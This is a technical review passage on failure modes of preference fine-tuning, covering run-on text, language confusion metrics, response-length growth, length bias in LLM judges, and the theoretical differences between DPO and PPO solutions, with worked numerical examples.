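| End-of-turn probability | Likely source of run-on text |
|---|---|
| Low before and after | SFT, for example missing end tokens or masked padding |
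| High before, low after | The preference stage, either its loss or its data |
| High before and after | The generation software, for example a wrong stop token or template |

In the second case, two more runs from the same SFT checkpoint would help show whether the loss or the data caused the problem. Both would use complete, correctly formatted pairs, but only one would include the end-of-turn token in the loss. If stopping gets worse only in that run, the objective is probably the cause. If it does not get worse in either run, the original data were the more likely cause. Diagnosing abrupt endings also requires measuring the end-of-turn probability in the middle of responses, where it should be close to zero.

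Lai and colleagues' results fall into the second row. Their SFT model stopped reliably, so a padding mistake during SFT is unlikely, and the replies were too short for truncation to be a plausible cause. But without a run that masks only the end token, it is unclear whether DPO weakened stopping through that token directly or through changes to the rest of the reply.

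## Switching into the wrong language

A model can answer a Korean question entirely in English, or answer in Korean but include an English sentence or a single foreign word. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, call all of these language confusion and distinguish errors that affect a whole response, a line or a word. In their experiments, preference fine-tuning often led models to write more lines in the right language but also to insert more stray foreign words.

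Mixing languages is an error only when the user wouldn't expect it. Bilingual people often mix languages, which linguists call code-switching, and a Japanese answer can properly contain the abbreviation "AI". Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, asked six native speakers of English or Korean which language they would expect in reply to prompts that mix the two, and kept the prompts on which at least two of them agreed. For over 92% of the simpler prompts, a reply in the other language would have bothered the annotators enough that they would specify a language next time.

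### Line-level and word-level pass rates

The Language Confusion Benchmark, which Marchisio and colleagues built, covers 15 languages. Its monolingual prompts are in the language the user wants back, while its cross-lingual prompts ask in English for an answer in another language. A language-identification program labels each line of a response, skipping lines of four words or fewer. Let $R$ be the set of responses, $E_L$ those with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ those with at least one wrong word. The line-level pass rate (LPR) and word-level pass rate (WPR) are

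$$\mathrm{LPR}=\frac{|R\setminus E_L|}{|R|},\qquad \mathrm{WPR}=\frac{|(R\setminus E_L)\setminus E_W|}{|R\setminus E_L|}$$

Suppose a model answers 200 Korean prompts. Twenty answers contain an English line, and 9 of the other 180 contain a stray English word. The LPR is 180/200, or 90%, and the WPR is 171/180, or 95%. Their product, 85.5%, is the share of answers with neither error.

The WPR can be misleading on its own because it excludes every response that fails the line test. Command R Base, a Cohere model that had not been fine-tuned, had a WPR of 100% but an LPR of 1.1% on the cross-lingual prompts.

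The word test is also narrow. In languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, it detects only uncapitalized English dictionary words. In Latin-script languages, it detects only characters from other scripts, so it would miss a switch from English to German. Marchisio and colleagues also stopped each response at 100 tokens, so the test would miss any later switch. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) still uses the benchmark's LPR, on the grounds that an answer in the wrong language leaves nothing valid to evaluate.

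### What each training stage changed

Marchisio and colleagues compared training stages by fine-tuning two versions of Command R Base. They trained one only on English data and the other on data that was 10% multilingual during SFT and 50% multilingual during preference fine-tuning.

| Model | Monolingual LPR | Cross-lingual LPR | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual WPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 86.2% | 1.1% | 98.7% | 100% |
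| Base, five examples in the prompt | 99.0% | 95.0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| English SFT | 77.8% | 78.3% | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| English SFT, then English preferences | 74.3% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 87.4% |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3% | 78.2% | 95.5% | 90.0% |
| Multilingual SFT, then multilingual preferences | 98.9% | 89.4% | 93.4% | 86.9% |

The paper's summary lists preference tuning among the things that reduce language confusion. The tuning mainly improved the cross-lingual LPR, which rose by 7 points with English data and 11 points with multilingual data. The WPR fell in all four comparisons, a drop noted in the paper's appendix.

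To see which effect was larger, one can multiply the LPR by the WPR for each of the six non-Latin-script languages in the word test and average the results. This gives the approximate share of responses with no detected error:

| Data and prompts | After SFT | After preference fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| English data, monolingual prompts | 64% | 57% |
| Multilingual data, monolingual prompts | 94% | 93% |
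| English data, cross-lingual prompts | 70% | 75% |
| Multilingual data, cross-lingual prompts | 74% | 79% |

So preference fine-tuning helped when an English prompt asked for another language but hurt when users wrote in their own language, especially if the training data were all English.

Part of the fall in the cross-lingual WPR could come from its denominator, which now includes responses that used to fail the line test and may be more likely to contain stray words. But this can't explain the Russian results in the monolingual test. With multilingual data, every Russian response passed the line test before and after preference fine-tuning, yet the WPR fell from 99.0% to 91.8%, or about seven more faulty responses in 100.

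The base model could stay in one language, since five examples in the prompt removed nearly all errors. The stray words appeared during fine-tuning, some as early as SFT.

### How lost probability could let in foreign words

Preference training has been found to sometimes make the responses it trains on less likely, and Marchisio and colleagues hypothesize that this is why WPR falls. If tokens in the right language lose probability, other tokens gain it, and random sampling will pick one from the wrong language more often.

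How often that happens depends on the sampling settings. The temperature $T$ divides every token's score before the softmax, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Nucleus sampling then keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p$, and picks one of those.

In the paper's worked example, the text so far is "the quick brown", with $p=0.75$. The candidates are "fox" with a score of 0.75, "dog" with 0.20, "cube" with −0.10, 狐狸 (Chinese for "fox") with −0.20, and "after" with −0.30. At $T=1$, the first three tokens have a total probability of 0.73, just short of $p$, so the Chinese word is also included and has a 16% chance of being sampled. At $T=0.5$, the first three reach 0.85, so the Chinese word is excluded.

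The example doesn't include any training, but it is easy to add. Suppose preference fine-tuning lowers the score of every English token by 0.3 and leaves the Chinese one alone:

| Temperature | Chance of the Chinese word before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 21% |
| 2.0 | 20% | 23% |

A modest loss of probability can therefore turn an impossible switch into a fairly common one, but a low enough temperature hides the change.

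Real models behave partly like this. In the finished Command R model, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the monolingual WPR from 97.2% to 86.5%, and to about 75% in Japanese and Chinese. The LPR fell only from 98.8% to 96.8%. Marchisio and colleagues examined 1,500 token positions in Chinese answers and found nine switches to English. The nucleus contained 3.6 tokens on average at the switches and 1.6 elsewhere, so the model tended to switch where probability was spread over more tokens.

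None of this shows that preference fine-tuning caused the flatter probabilities, and Marchisio and colleagues present the idea only as worth exploring. They suggest that training makes common English words less likely and rare tokens more likely. But the stray words counted in the word test's six languages are English, so making common English words less likely should reduce the errors. The hypothesis works better if the tokens that lose probability are in the language of the answer, such as Korean tokens in a Korean answer. Multilingual preference data could have that effect directly, while English data could have it only through parameters that the languages share.

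The squeezing effect would instead prevent accidental switches wherever the most likely token is in the right language, but often it isn't. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B on text chosen to provoke switching, at positions where a token from another language was among the candidates for sampling. The wrong-language token was the most likely one 57% of the time. Where it was, squeezing would make a switch more likely, and lowering the temperature wouldn't prevent it. A token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time, so software that blocks the wrong languages during generation would usually have an alternative.

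### Stray letters and wrong replies in newer models

The best recent comparison of training stages comes from Oh and colleagues, who tested Olmo models with 32 billion parameters on questions mixing Korean and English. They counted responses containing characters from an unrelated script, such as Russian or Japanese, but ignored Chinese characters, which Korean writers sometimes use.

| Model | Stray characters, mainly Korean prompts | Stray characters, mainly English prompts |
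|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.24% | 0.38% |
| SFT | 1.88% | 0.64% |
| SFT and DPO | 7.77% | 3.45% |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 10.25% | 3.45% |

The rate was at least four times as high after DPO as after SFT. In one answer, the DPO model wrote the Korean word for "colonialism" partly in Cyrillic letters, and it still sounded roughly right. English-heavy data doesn't easily explain such errors, because the letters weren't English.

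Length may account for some of the increase. A longer answer has more chances to contain a stray character, and preference fine-tuning often makes answers longer. The 2024 benchmark limits this effect by capping answers at 100 tokens, and the WPR fell there too.

Other current results depend heavily on what counts as an error. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. On the benchmark's cross-lingual prompts, 94% of responses were free of language confusion if English words were acceptable, but only 44% were if any English counted as an error.

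Much larger models can also choose the wrong language for the whole answer. Oh and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. When English questions contained Korean nouns, GPT-5.1 replied in English only 21.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro only 20.2%. When Korean questions contained English nouns, both replied in Korean every time. Both nearly always used the right language when the prompt named it, so they could write in that language but had misidentified which one the user wanted.

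### Tülu 2 and English preference data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, noticed early on that DPO hurt multilingual performance. They trained the Tülu 2 models from Llama 2 with SFT and then DPO on UltraFeedback, using mostly English data in both stages. They tested the models on TydiQA, a benchmark of questions about passages in many languages. Its F1 score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

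| Size | Llama 2 base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 51.2 | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| 13 billion parameters | 56.5 | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| 70 billion parameters | 62.6 | 53.6 | 35.8 |

Most other test scores changed little. Ivison and colleagues suggest that English-heavy DPO pushed multilingual answers further out of distribution, and that adding multilingual data to both training stages might help.

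But the scores don't show that the models switched languages, because F1 also penalizes extra words. A correct two-word answer scores 100 on its own but 33 inside a ten-word sentence. DPO had made the largest model's answers 40% longer on another test, so some of the 18-point drop may come from wordier answers in the right language. Separating the two effects would require checking the language of the outputs.

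### Teaching the output language with preference pairs

Developers can also use preference pairs to correct switching. Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2024) found in *Adapting LLMs to Hebrew* that their DictaLM 2.0 model sometimes changed language during a conversation. They had already translated UltraFeedback into Hebrew, so English-only preference data can't have been the cause. They added pairs in which the two responses differed only in language and the preferred one was in the language of the prompt. These pairs came from both Hebrew and English conversations and made up about 10% of the DPO data.

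Since the two responses in each pair have the same content and quality, the model can learn little from them except which language to use. Using prompts in both languages also keeps the model from learning to prefer Hebrew regardless of the prompt. The account gives no switching rates, so it is unclear how well the remedy worked or whether DPO had contributed to the fault.

The problem returned in Dicta-LM 3.0, even though its SFT data included conversations that changed language to teach the model to follow the user's language. Shmidman and colleagues again created preference pairs, this time to discourage the model from switching to the language of a tool result.

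Oh and colleagues measured the effect of a similar remedy. They gave an Olmo model that had already gone through DPO one more pass of DPO on 1,079 pairs. The prompts mixed English and Korean within a sentence, and the preferred response was in the sentence's main language. Both responses in a pair usually came from the model itself.

| Prompt | Right language before | Right language after |
|---|---|---|
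| English with Korean nouns | 57.4% | 66.3% |
| Korean with English nouns | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| English instruction, Korean text | 47.9% | 43.8% |
| Korean instruction, English text | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| English with Chinese nouns | 32.5% | 49.1% |
| Chinese with English nouns | 97.4% | 95.9% |

(The gains for the two kinds of English sentence are slightly smaller in the paper's text than in its table.) The improvement with Chinese is striking because the training pairs contained no Chinese. But the model still answered half of those questions in the wrong language, and it got worse when an English instruction came with a Korean text. The test also classifies each response by the language of most of its sentences, so it can't show whether the extra DPO made stray characters more or less common.

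Choo and colleagues compared several remedies for stray text. For DPO, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from each model and paired one without confusion with one that had it. Their own method, TLPO, finds the position where the wrong language first appears, tries the 16 most likely tokens there and updates the model at that position only. The averages below treat English words as acceptable:

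| Training | Responses without confusion | Words without confusion | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.68% | 99.92% | 58.35% |
| SFT | 99.14% | 99.92% | 50.71% |
| DPO | 98.31% | 99.72% | 55.94% |
| TLPO | 99.19% | 99.98% | 58.08% |

DPO halved the share of responses with any confusion but more than tripled the share of wrong words, from 0.08% to 0.28%, so the affected responses seem to have become much worse. (Choo and colleagues also call their word measure a "word pass rate", but it is a share of words, while the benchmark's WPR is a share of responses.)

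When Llama 3.1 8B answered mathematics problems in Arabic after DPO, only 1.74% of its answers (about 21 of 1,209) contained any language confusion, yet 1.84% of all its words were in the wrong language. Those words were all in the 21 or so confused answers, so these answers must have been longer than average, even if every word in them was in the wrong language. That would fit a model that switches script and then keeps writing, although the averages can't confirm it.

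### Data, objective and base model

English-heavy training data are the best-supported cause of whole lines in the wrong language. In the Command R experiment, English SFT made monolingual answers worse before any preference training, and a small share of multilingual data almost eliminated the problem. But English-heavy data should make models switch to English, and in the tests by Oh and colleagues the models mostly switched away from it.

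The main evidence that the preference objective is to blame is that stray words and characters became more common after preference fine-tuning, even with multilingual data. In the DPO runs by Choo and colleagues, the share of words in the wrong language rose although every pair rewarded the right language. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can also cause language drift, so DPO's objective is not necessarily the one at fault. None of these studies compares DPO with SFT on the same preferred responses, which would help separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. Developers could also count stray characters in the preferred responses, since a model may be imitating them.

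The base model probably influences which language a model wrongly switches into. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) trained models to forget some material, using only English text. Afterwards Qwen2, a multilingual model from China, answered mostly in Chinese regardless of the language of the question, while Llama 2, which was trained mainly on English, didn't switch. Unlearning is not preference fine-tuning, but the result suggests that the same kind of training can cause severe switching in one model and none in another.

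## Responses that grow longer

Preference fine-tuning often makes answers longer, even when the prompts don't ask for more detail. Ivison and colleagues measured this for their Tülu 2 models on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model.

| Size | Average length after SFT | Average length after DPO | Win rate after SFT | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
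| 7 billion parameters | 1,248 | 1,437 | 73.9% | 85.1% |
| 13 billion parameters | 1,034 | 1,414 | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| 70 billion parameters | 1,011 | 1,414 | 86.6% | 95.1% |

After DPO, the three models' answers grew by 15%, 37% and 40%. Their win rates also rose, but these don't show whether GPT-4 preferred the answers because they were better or because they were longer. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores each answer by itself, the two larger models improved but the smallest didn't (6.30 before DPO and 6.27 after). The starting model also matters. Zephyr-Beta, another 7-billion-parameter model trained with much the same DPO recipe and data, had an average answer length of 2,721.

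Responses can grow longer because of the judges, the objective or a failure to stop. If judges favor long answers, the preference data train the model to write them. The DPO objective sums log-probabilities over tokens, which gives long responses more influence. A model that fails to produce its end-of-turn token keeps writing regardless of what the judges preferred.

The average length doesn't show whether answers grew longer in general or a few ran to the token limit. Suppose a model's answers are all 200 tokens long, and after training 2% of them run to a limit of 4,096 tokens while the rest stay the same. The average rises 39%, to 278 tokens, which is about the increase in the largest Tülu 2 model. The median would still be 200, so it would distinguish the two cases.

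### What the token sum does to a margin

Suppose training makes every token of a preferred response about 2% more likely, a gain of 0.02 in log-probability per token, and leaves the rejected response unchanged. The margin is then 1 for a 50-token preferred response and 10 for a 500-token one. At $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64 for the shorter response and to 0.31 for the longer one, although the change per token is the same.

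Suppose the preferred response has 500 tokens, the rejected one has 50, and every token in both gains 0.02. The margin is $10-1=9$, even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better. If the lengths are reversed, the same change produces a margin of −9.

Training on a pair whose preferred response is longer can also lengthen new answers. Suppose a model's only decision is whether to stop after each sentence, and it stops with a probability of 10%, so its answers average 10 sentences. The preferred response has 25 sentences and the rejected one has 3. Lowering the stopping probability to 5% raises the probability of continuing from 0.90 to 0.95, which adds 0.054 to the log-probability of each decision to continue. The preferred response contains 24 such decisions and the rejected one contains 2. Each also contains one decision to stop, so those terms cancel. The margin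 between their log-probabilities therefore grows by $22\times0.054=1.19$, and the average answer doubles to 20 sentences.

A pair whose preferred response is the shorter one initially pushes just as strongly toward shorter answers. In this simple model, the token sum amplifies whatever length difference the data contain but doesn't favor longer answers by itself. In most preference datasets, the preferred responses are somewhat longer.

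### A small bias in the data and a large one in the output

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, made the first dedicated study of this problem in DPO. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues and on the TL;DR summaries. The length bias in both datasets is small:

| Dataset | Mean length of preferred responses | Mean length of rejected responses |
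|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| TL;DR summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 |

The preferred responses are only 5% and 8% longer, but the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ produced longer answers.

To counter this, Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward and then repeat the DPO derivation. The reward that explains the judgements becomes

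$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)+\alpha|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. As before, $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves the regularized loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta m+\alpha(|y^+|-|y^-|)\big)\big]$$

The new term accounts for part of each judgement by length, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn that part. If $\alpha=0.01$ and the preferred response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term is 1. The factor in the pair's training weight that is $\sigma(-\beta m)$ in ordinary DPO then starts at 0.27 instead of 0.50. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the factor starts at 0.73.

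The regularized models wrote answers only slightly longer than the SFT model's. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each model with the preferred answers in the data. At the same $\beta$, regularization slightly raised the win rate on dialogue and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Regularized models with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models with $\beta=0.5$, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

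These models had also moved further from the reference model in KL divergence than the ordinary models with answers of the same length. So length isn't simply a measure of how far training has changed a model.

Park and colleagues also suggest that ordinary DPO often seems to stop improving early because it quickly exploits the judge's bias toward longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers. On the dialogues, ordinary DPO nearly doubled answer length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. The regularized model improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

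"Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization" traces the growth in length to responses unlike those in the training data. DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the datasets' answers, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on answers written by the trained models. The paper concludes that the implicit reward generalizes poorly to unfamiliar text, as separate reward models do.

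But part of that correlation follows from how the implicit reward is defined. For text sampled from the trained model, each token's expected implicit reward is $\beta$ times a KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer samples therefore tend to have a higher total reward, whether or not the model has learned to favor length. The study also covers only one model size and two small datasets, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in larger models.

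### Longer answers without more training

Rafailov and colleagues found in *From r to Q* that decoding with beam search can make a DPO model's answers much longer without changing the model. Beam search keeps several of the most likely partial responses at every step and extends each one. The researchers tested Pythia models trained on TL;DR with three values of $\beta$, using 256 held-out prompts and GPT-4 as the judge.

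With five beams, win rates rose by 10–15%. With more than five, answers became much longer and win rates fell, even though GPT-4 is known to rate longer answers higher. Rafailov and colleagues had shown that searching for likely text under a DPO model amounts to searching for text with a high learned reward. They interpret the result as over-optimization, in which a stronger search finds responses that the learned reward overrates.

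The way beam search ranks candidates may also have contributed. Each extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, so ranking by the total favors short answers. But many implementations rank by the average per token, and padding or a loop of very predictable tokens can keep that average high. Running the same search on the SFT model would have helped separate the two explanations.

### How judges hide the drift

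If the judge that compares finished models favors length, as the judges behind the training data often did, longer answers look like progress. The effect can be large. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, changed nothing but an instruction asking for concise or detailed answers:

| Model and metric | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
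| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, raw win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo was also the baseline, which is why its standard score is 50%. The length-controlled win rate is an estimate of how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues first fit a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

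$$P(\text{model wins})=\sigma\Big(a+\phi\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s}+c\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and $\Delta$ is the difference in length, which they divide by its standard deviation $s$. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much length affects the decision. The last term allows for prompts that are especially easy or hard for the baseline. They then set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 prompts.

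Suppose a model's answer to some prompt is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its predicted chance of winning is 60%, and $\phi=0.53$. The length term is $0.53\times0.76=0.40$. A 60% chance corresponds to 0.41 inside $\sigma$. Subtracting the length term leaves nearly zero, so the corrected chance is about 50%.

Across the models on the leaderboard, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging, though people's votes may also favor longer answers. Dubois and colleagues also limited how large $\phi$ can become. Without this limit, a developer could cut a model's weak answers short, and the regression would attribute their poor results to length.

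Length-controlled win rates only partly correct for length. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points when told to answer in detail rather than concisely, although some of that gain may reflect more useful content. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the length limit in the prompt raised one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%. The metric also doesn't correct for any preference the judge has for lists or other formatting.

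Rare failures barely affect a model's win rate. If 1% of its answers run to the length limit and lose every comparison, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point.

### Averaging over tokens

SimPO, a method that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced in *SimPO*, replaces the sum over tokens with an average:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

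The constant $\gamma$ sets a target for the difference between the two averages. SimPO also drops the reference model, which makes averaging essential. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −0.5, so a 500-token response has a total of −250 and a 50-token response has −25. Without averaging, a pair whose preferred response is the longer one starts with a margin of −225, and the loss strongly favors raising that response's probability, while a pair with the lengths reversed starts at +225 and has almost no effect on the model. DPO avoids this imbalance because every margin starts at zero.

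Meng and colleagues tested SimPO without averaging log-probability over the response's tokens. The length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for a Mistral model they had first supervised fine-tuned themselves, and from 32.1% to 19.1% for an existing instruction-tuned Mistral model. Without averaging, the models produced long, repetitive text. On held-out responses, the correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO.

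SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of the paper's four main settings, by up to 26% on AlpacaEval 2, so a lower correlation does not guarantee shorter answers. One possible reason is that the preferred responses in the data still tend to be longer, and averaging doesn't remove that bias. The end-of-turn token has a weight of 1/50 in the average for a 50-token response but only 1/500 for a 500-token one. When the longer response is preferred, the penalty for ending the short one is therefore larger than the reward for ending the long one.

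Whether a model's length-controlled win rate exceeds its raw one depends on the baseline's length, not on how much the model has changed. Meng and colleagues nevertheless treat a higher length-controlled rate as a sign that a model barely exploits length. SimPO increased the average length of Gemma 2 9B's answers from 1,571 to 1,833, but they were still shorter than the baseline's, which averaged about 2,049, so controlling for length raised the model's win rate from 65.9% to 72.4%. Detecting growth in length requires comparing a model's answers with those from its own SFT checkpoint.

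### Giving extra tokens less weight

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO's loss is itself sensitive to response length. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and find that the derivatives are inversely proportional to those probabilities. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so their derivatives are much larger. They conclude that DPO strongly raises the probability of the preferred response when it is the longer one, but that when the rejected response is longer, DPO mainly suppresses it without necessarily making the shorter response more likely.

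The calculation is correct, but it depends on measuring change in plain probability. The derivatives with respect to the two responses' log-probabilities are equal in size. But a response's log-probability has one term per token, so a longer response usually produces a larger update to the parameters.

Their method, LD-DPO, is useful regardless of that argument. It counts tokens fully up to the length of the shorter response and gives the longer response's remaining tokens a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.5, a 500-token response paired with a 50-token one counts as 275 tokens. Liu and colleagues compared it with other methods on Llama 3 8B, using AlpacaEval 2:

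| Training | Tokens, own SFT model | Length-controlled win rate | Tokens, Instruct model | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 167 | 8.4% | 326 | 38.3% |
| DPO | 235 | 12.6% | 393 | 40.2% |
| Length-regularized DPO | 155 | 12.2% | 318 | 41.1% |
| SimPO | 194 | 10.0% | 374 | 39.1% |
| LD-DPO | 144 | 16.8% | 308 | 44.0% |

DPO lengthened answers on this benchmark by 8–41% across six settings with three model families. The effect is less uniform than the paper suggests, because DPO shortened Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers on MT-Bench from 359 tokens to 321. SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were slightly shorter than DPO's in all six settings, whereas Meng and colleagues usually found the reverse.

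The best weight for the extra tokens was 0.3 for the Llama 2 chat model, 0.5 for Llama 3 Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 Instruct. No model did best with a weight of zero, which suggests that the extra tokens carry some information about quality.

Reducing the weight of extra tokens only in preferred responses shortened Llama 3 Instruct's answers by 41 tokens, and doing so only in rejected responses shortened them by 42. The second result doesn't fit the stop-or-continue model above. In that model, penalizing a long rejected response makes answers shorter, so weakening the penalty should have made them longer.

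### Length in current training

Newer work still finds length bias in preference data. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer, yet preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter for safety.

Data generation can introduce the length bias even when no judge chooses the preferred responses. Developers sometimes take all the preferred responses from one model and all the rejected ones from another. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) finds that in pairs from Qwen and Gemma models, the model being trained can trivially tell the two responses apart by length. A length-normalized loss reduced this problem. But data from two Olmo 2 models whose responses differed little in length still gave poor results, and the paper examines formatting habits, such as bold text, as another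 shortcut.

Reward models no longer all err toward longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gave them a concise correct answer, a wordy correct answer and an incorrect answer to each mathematics question in a set. An older model rewarded wordiness, while state-of-the-art ones could penalize it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which two methods of removing length bias each made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favored the longer answer.

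Reinforcement learning without preference pairs also changes response length. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), a Qwen vision-language model's answers became much shorter when it trained on one dataset, but longer when the training also included a mathematical dataset. The paper attributes such changes partly to data and rewards and partly to a length bias in the loss. Scoring answers against a checklist can also make them longer. In one case in *Reward Bias Substitution*, 90.2% of the score came from criteria for whether an answer includes something, and longer answers met more of those criteria.

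Output can grow longer even when the preferred responses in the training data are mostly the shorter ones. The byte-level model's average output tripled in length after training on such data.

### When a longer answer is a better answer

A longer answer is better when the reader needs the added text, such as a step in a proof or a condition that changes medical advice. *Every FLOP Counts* reports that length-regularized DPO shortened the answers of Ant Group's Ling model, but plain DPO gave better results, especially in mathematics and coding. Ant Group's developers suspect that the length penalty discouraged the detailed solutions that hard problems require.

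Someone who asks which language people speak in Argentina may want one word or a paragraph on how Argentine Spanish differs from other varieties. *One Bias After Another* therefore allows reward models to take length into account, but says that length alone should not change the reward when two answers are equally correct.

Added text is degenerate when a reader could delete it and lose nothing. A 60-token reply that gives the capital of Australia three times contains such text, but a 2,000-token derivation may not.

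## Fixed preference pairs compared with freshly sampled responses

Most of the faulty models described so far learned from a fixed set of preference pairs with DPO or a similar method, so either the objective or the data could have caused the failures. Researchers have tried to separate the two by running DPO on fresh responses from the model being trained, or by replacing DPO with reinforcement learning. Fresh responses generally help, but several of the failures still occur with either change.

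### Responses that nobody compared

A preference dataset usually contains two responses per prompt, out of an enormous number of possible ones. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that minimizing the DPO loss does not determine how a model spreads probability over responses outside the data. If a model minimizes the loss, we can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data for one prompt by the same factor, spread the remaining probability over other responses in any way, and get another model that minimizes it. This works because the factor cancels out of every margin.

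For example, suppose the responses in the data have a total probability of 0.6. Dividing each of their probabilities by 100 leaves 0.006, and the other 0.994 could go to repeated text without changing the loss.

Another theorem in the paper seems to imply the opposite. Under this theorem, one training step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often than the model predicts, and leaves the probability of a response outside the data unchanged. This can't be exactly true because probabilities must add up to one. The theorem also ignores how training on one response changes the probabilities of others, and nothing in the loss corrects those changes for responses outside the data.

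Sampling new responses from the current model can correct faults that develop during training, but only if the judge recognizes them. Suppose a partly trained model has begun to loop in 2% of its responses. If the fixed data contain no loops, no pair directly penalizes looping. But if the model generates two new responses to each of 10,000 prompts, about 390 pairs will contain one looping response and one clean one. If the judge ranks the clean responses higher, training on these pairs will discourage looping. For a fault that affects one response in 10,000, the expected number of such pairs is only two. Fresh sampling therefore works much better against common faults than rare ones.

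### The solutions open to PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues, whose three-response example appeared earlier, compared the solutions that PPO and DPO can reach from the same preference data. Let $\Pi_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ be the set of models that result from fitting a reward model as well as possible and then maximizing the KL-penalized reward. Let $\Pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ be the set of models that minimize the DPO loss. Their theorem states that the first set is a proper subset of the second:

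$$\Pi_{\mathrm{PPO}}\subsetneq\Pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

DPO can reach every PPO solution, including bad ones that PPO finds by exploiting errors in its reward model. Any model $\pi$ has an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and its DPO loss equals the loss of a reward model with those scores. The lowest possible loss is therefore the same for DPO and reward modeling. If PPO perfectly maximizes a best-fitting reward $r$, the resulting model's implicit reward differs from $r$ only by a constant for each prompt, so the model also has the lowest possible DPO loss.

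The three-response example proves the other half of the theorem by giving a DPO solution that PPO can't reach. But the example needs a reference probability of exactly zero, which real language models never give. If the reference model and the DPO solution both give every response a nonzero probability, perfect PPO training with the solution's implicit reward as the reward model returns the same solution. The sets of DPO and PPO solutions are then identical, apart from limiting cases, provided the reward model can assign any scores.

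The theorem is therefore weak evidence that PPO is safer for real language models. In practice, the two methods differ in which solution training finds. PPO generates new responses throughout training and applies both the reward and the KL penalty to them, while DPO computes its loss only on the fixed pairs.

In Xu and colleagues' test with eight prompts and eight responses, the separate reward model overrated some unseen responses, much as DPO did, yet PPO learned the correct response to each prompt. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which can limit the effect of an overrated score but doesn't cancel it. At the exact optimum, a response still becomes more probable than under the reference model if its $e^{r/\beta}$ is above the average for that model's responses.

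### Matching the model to the data

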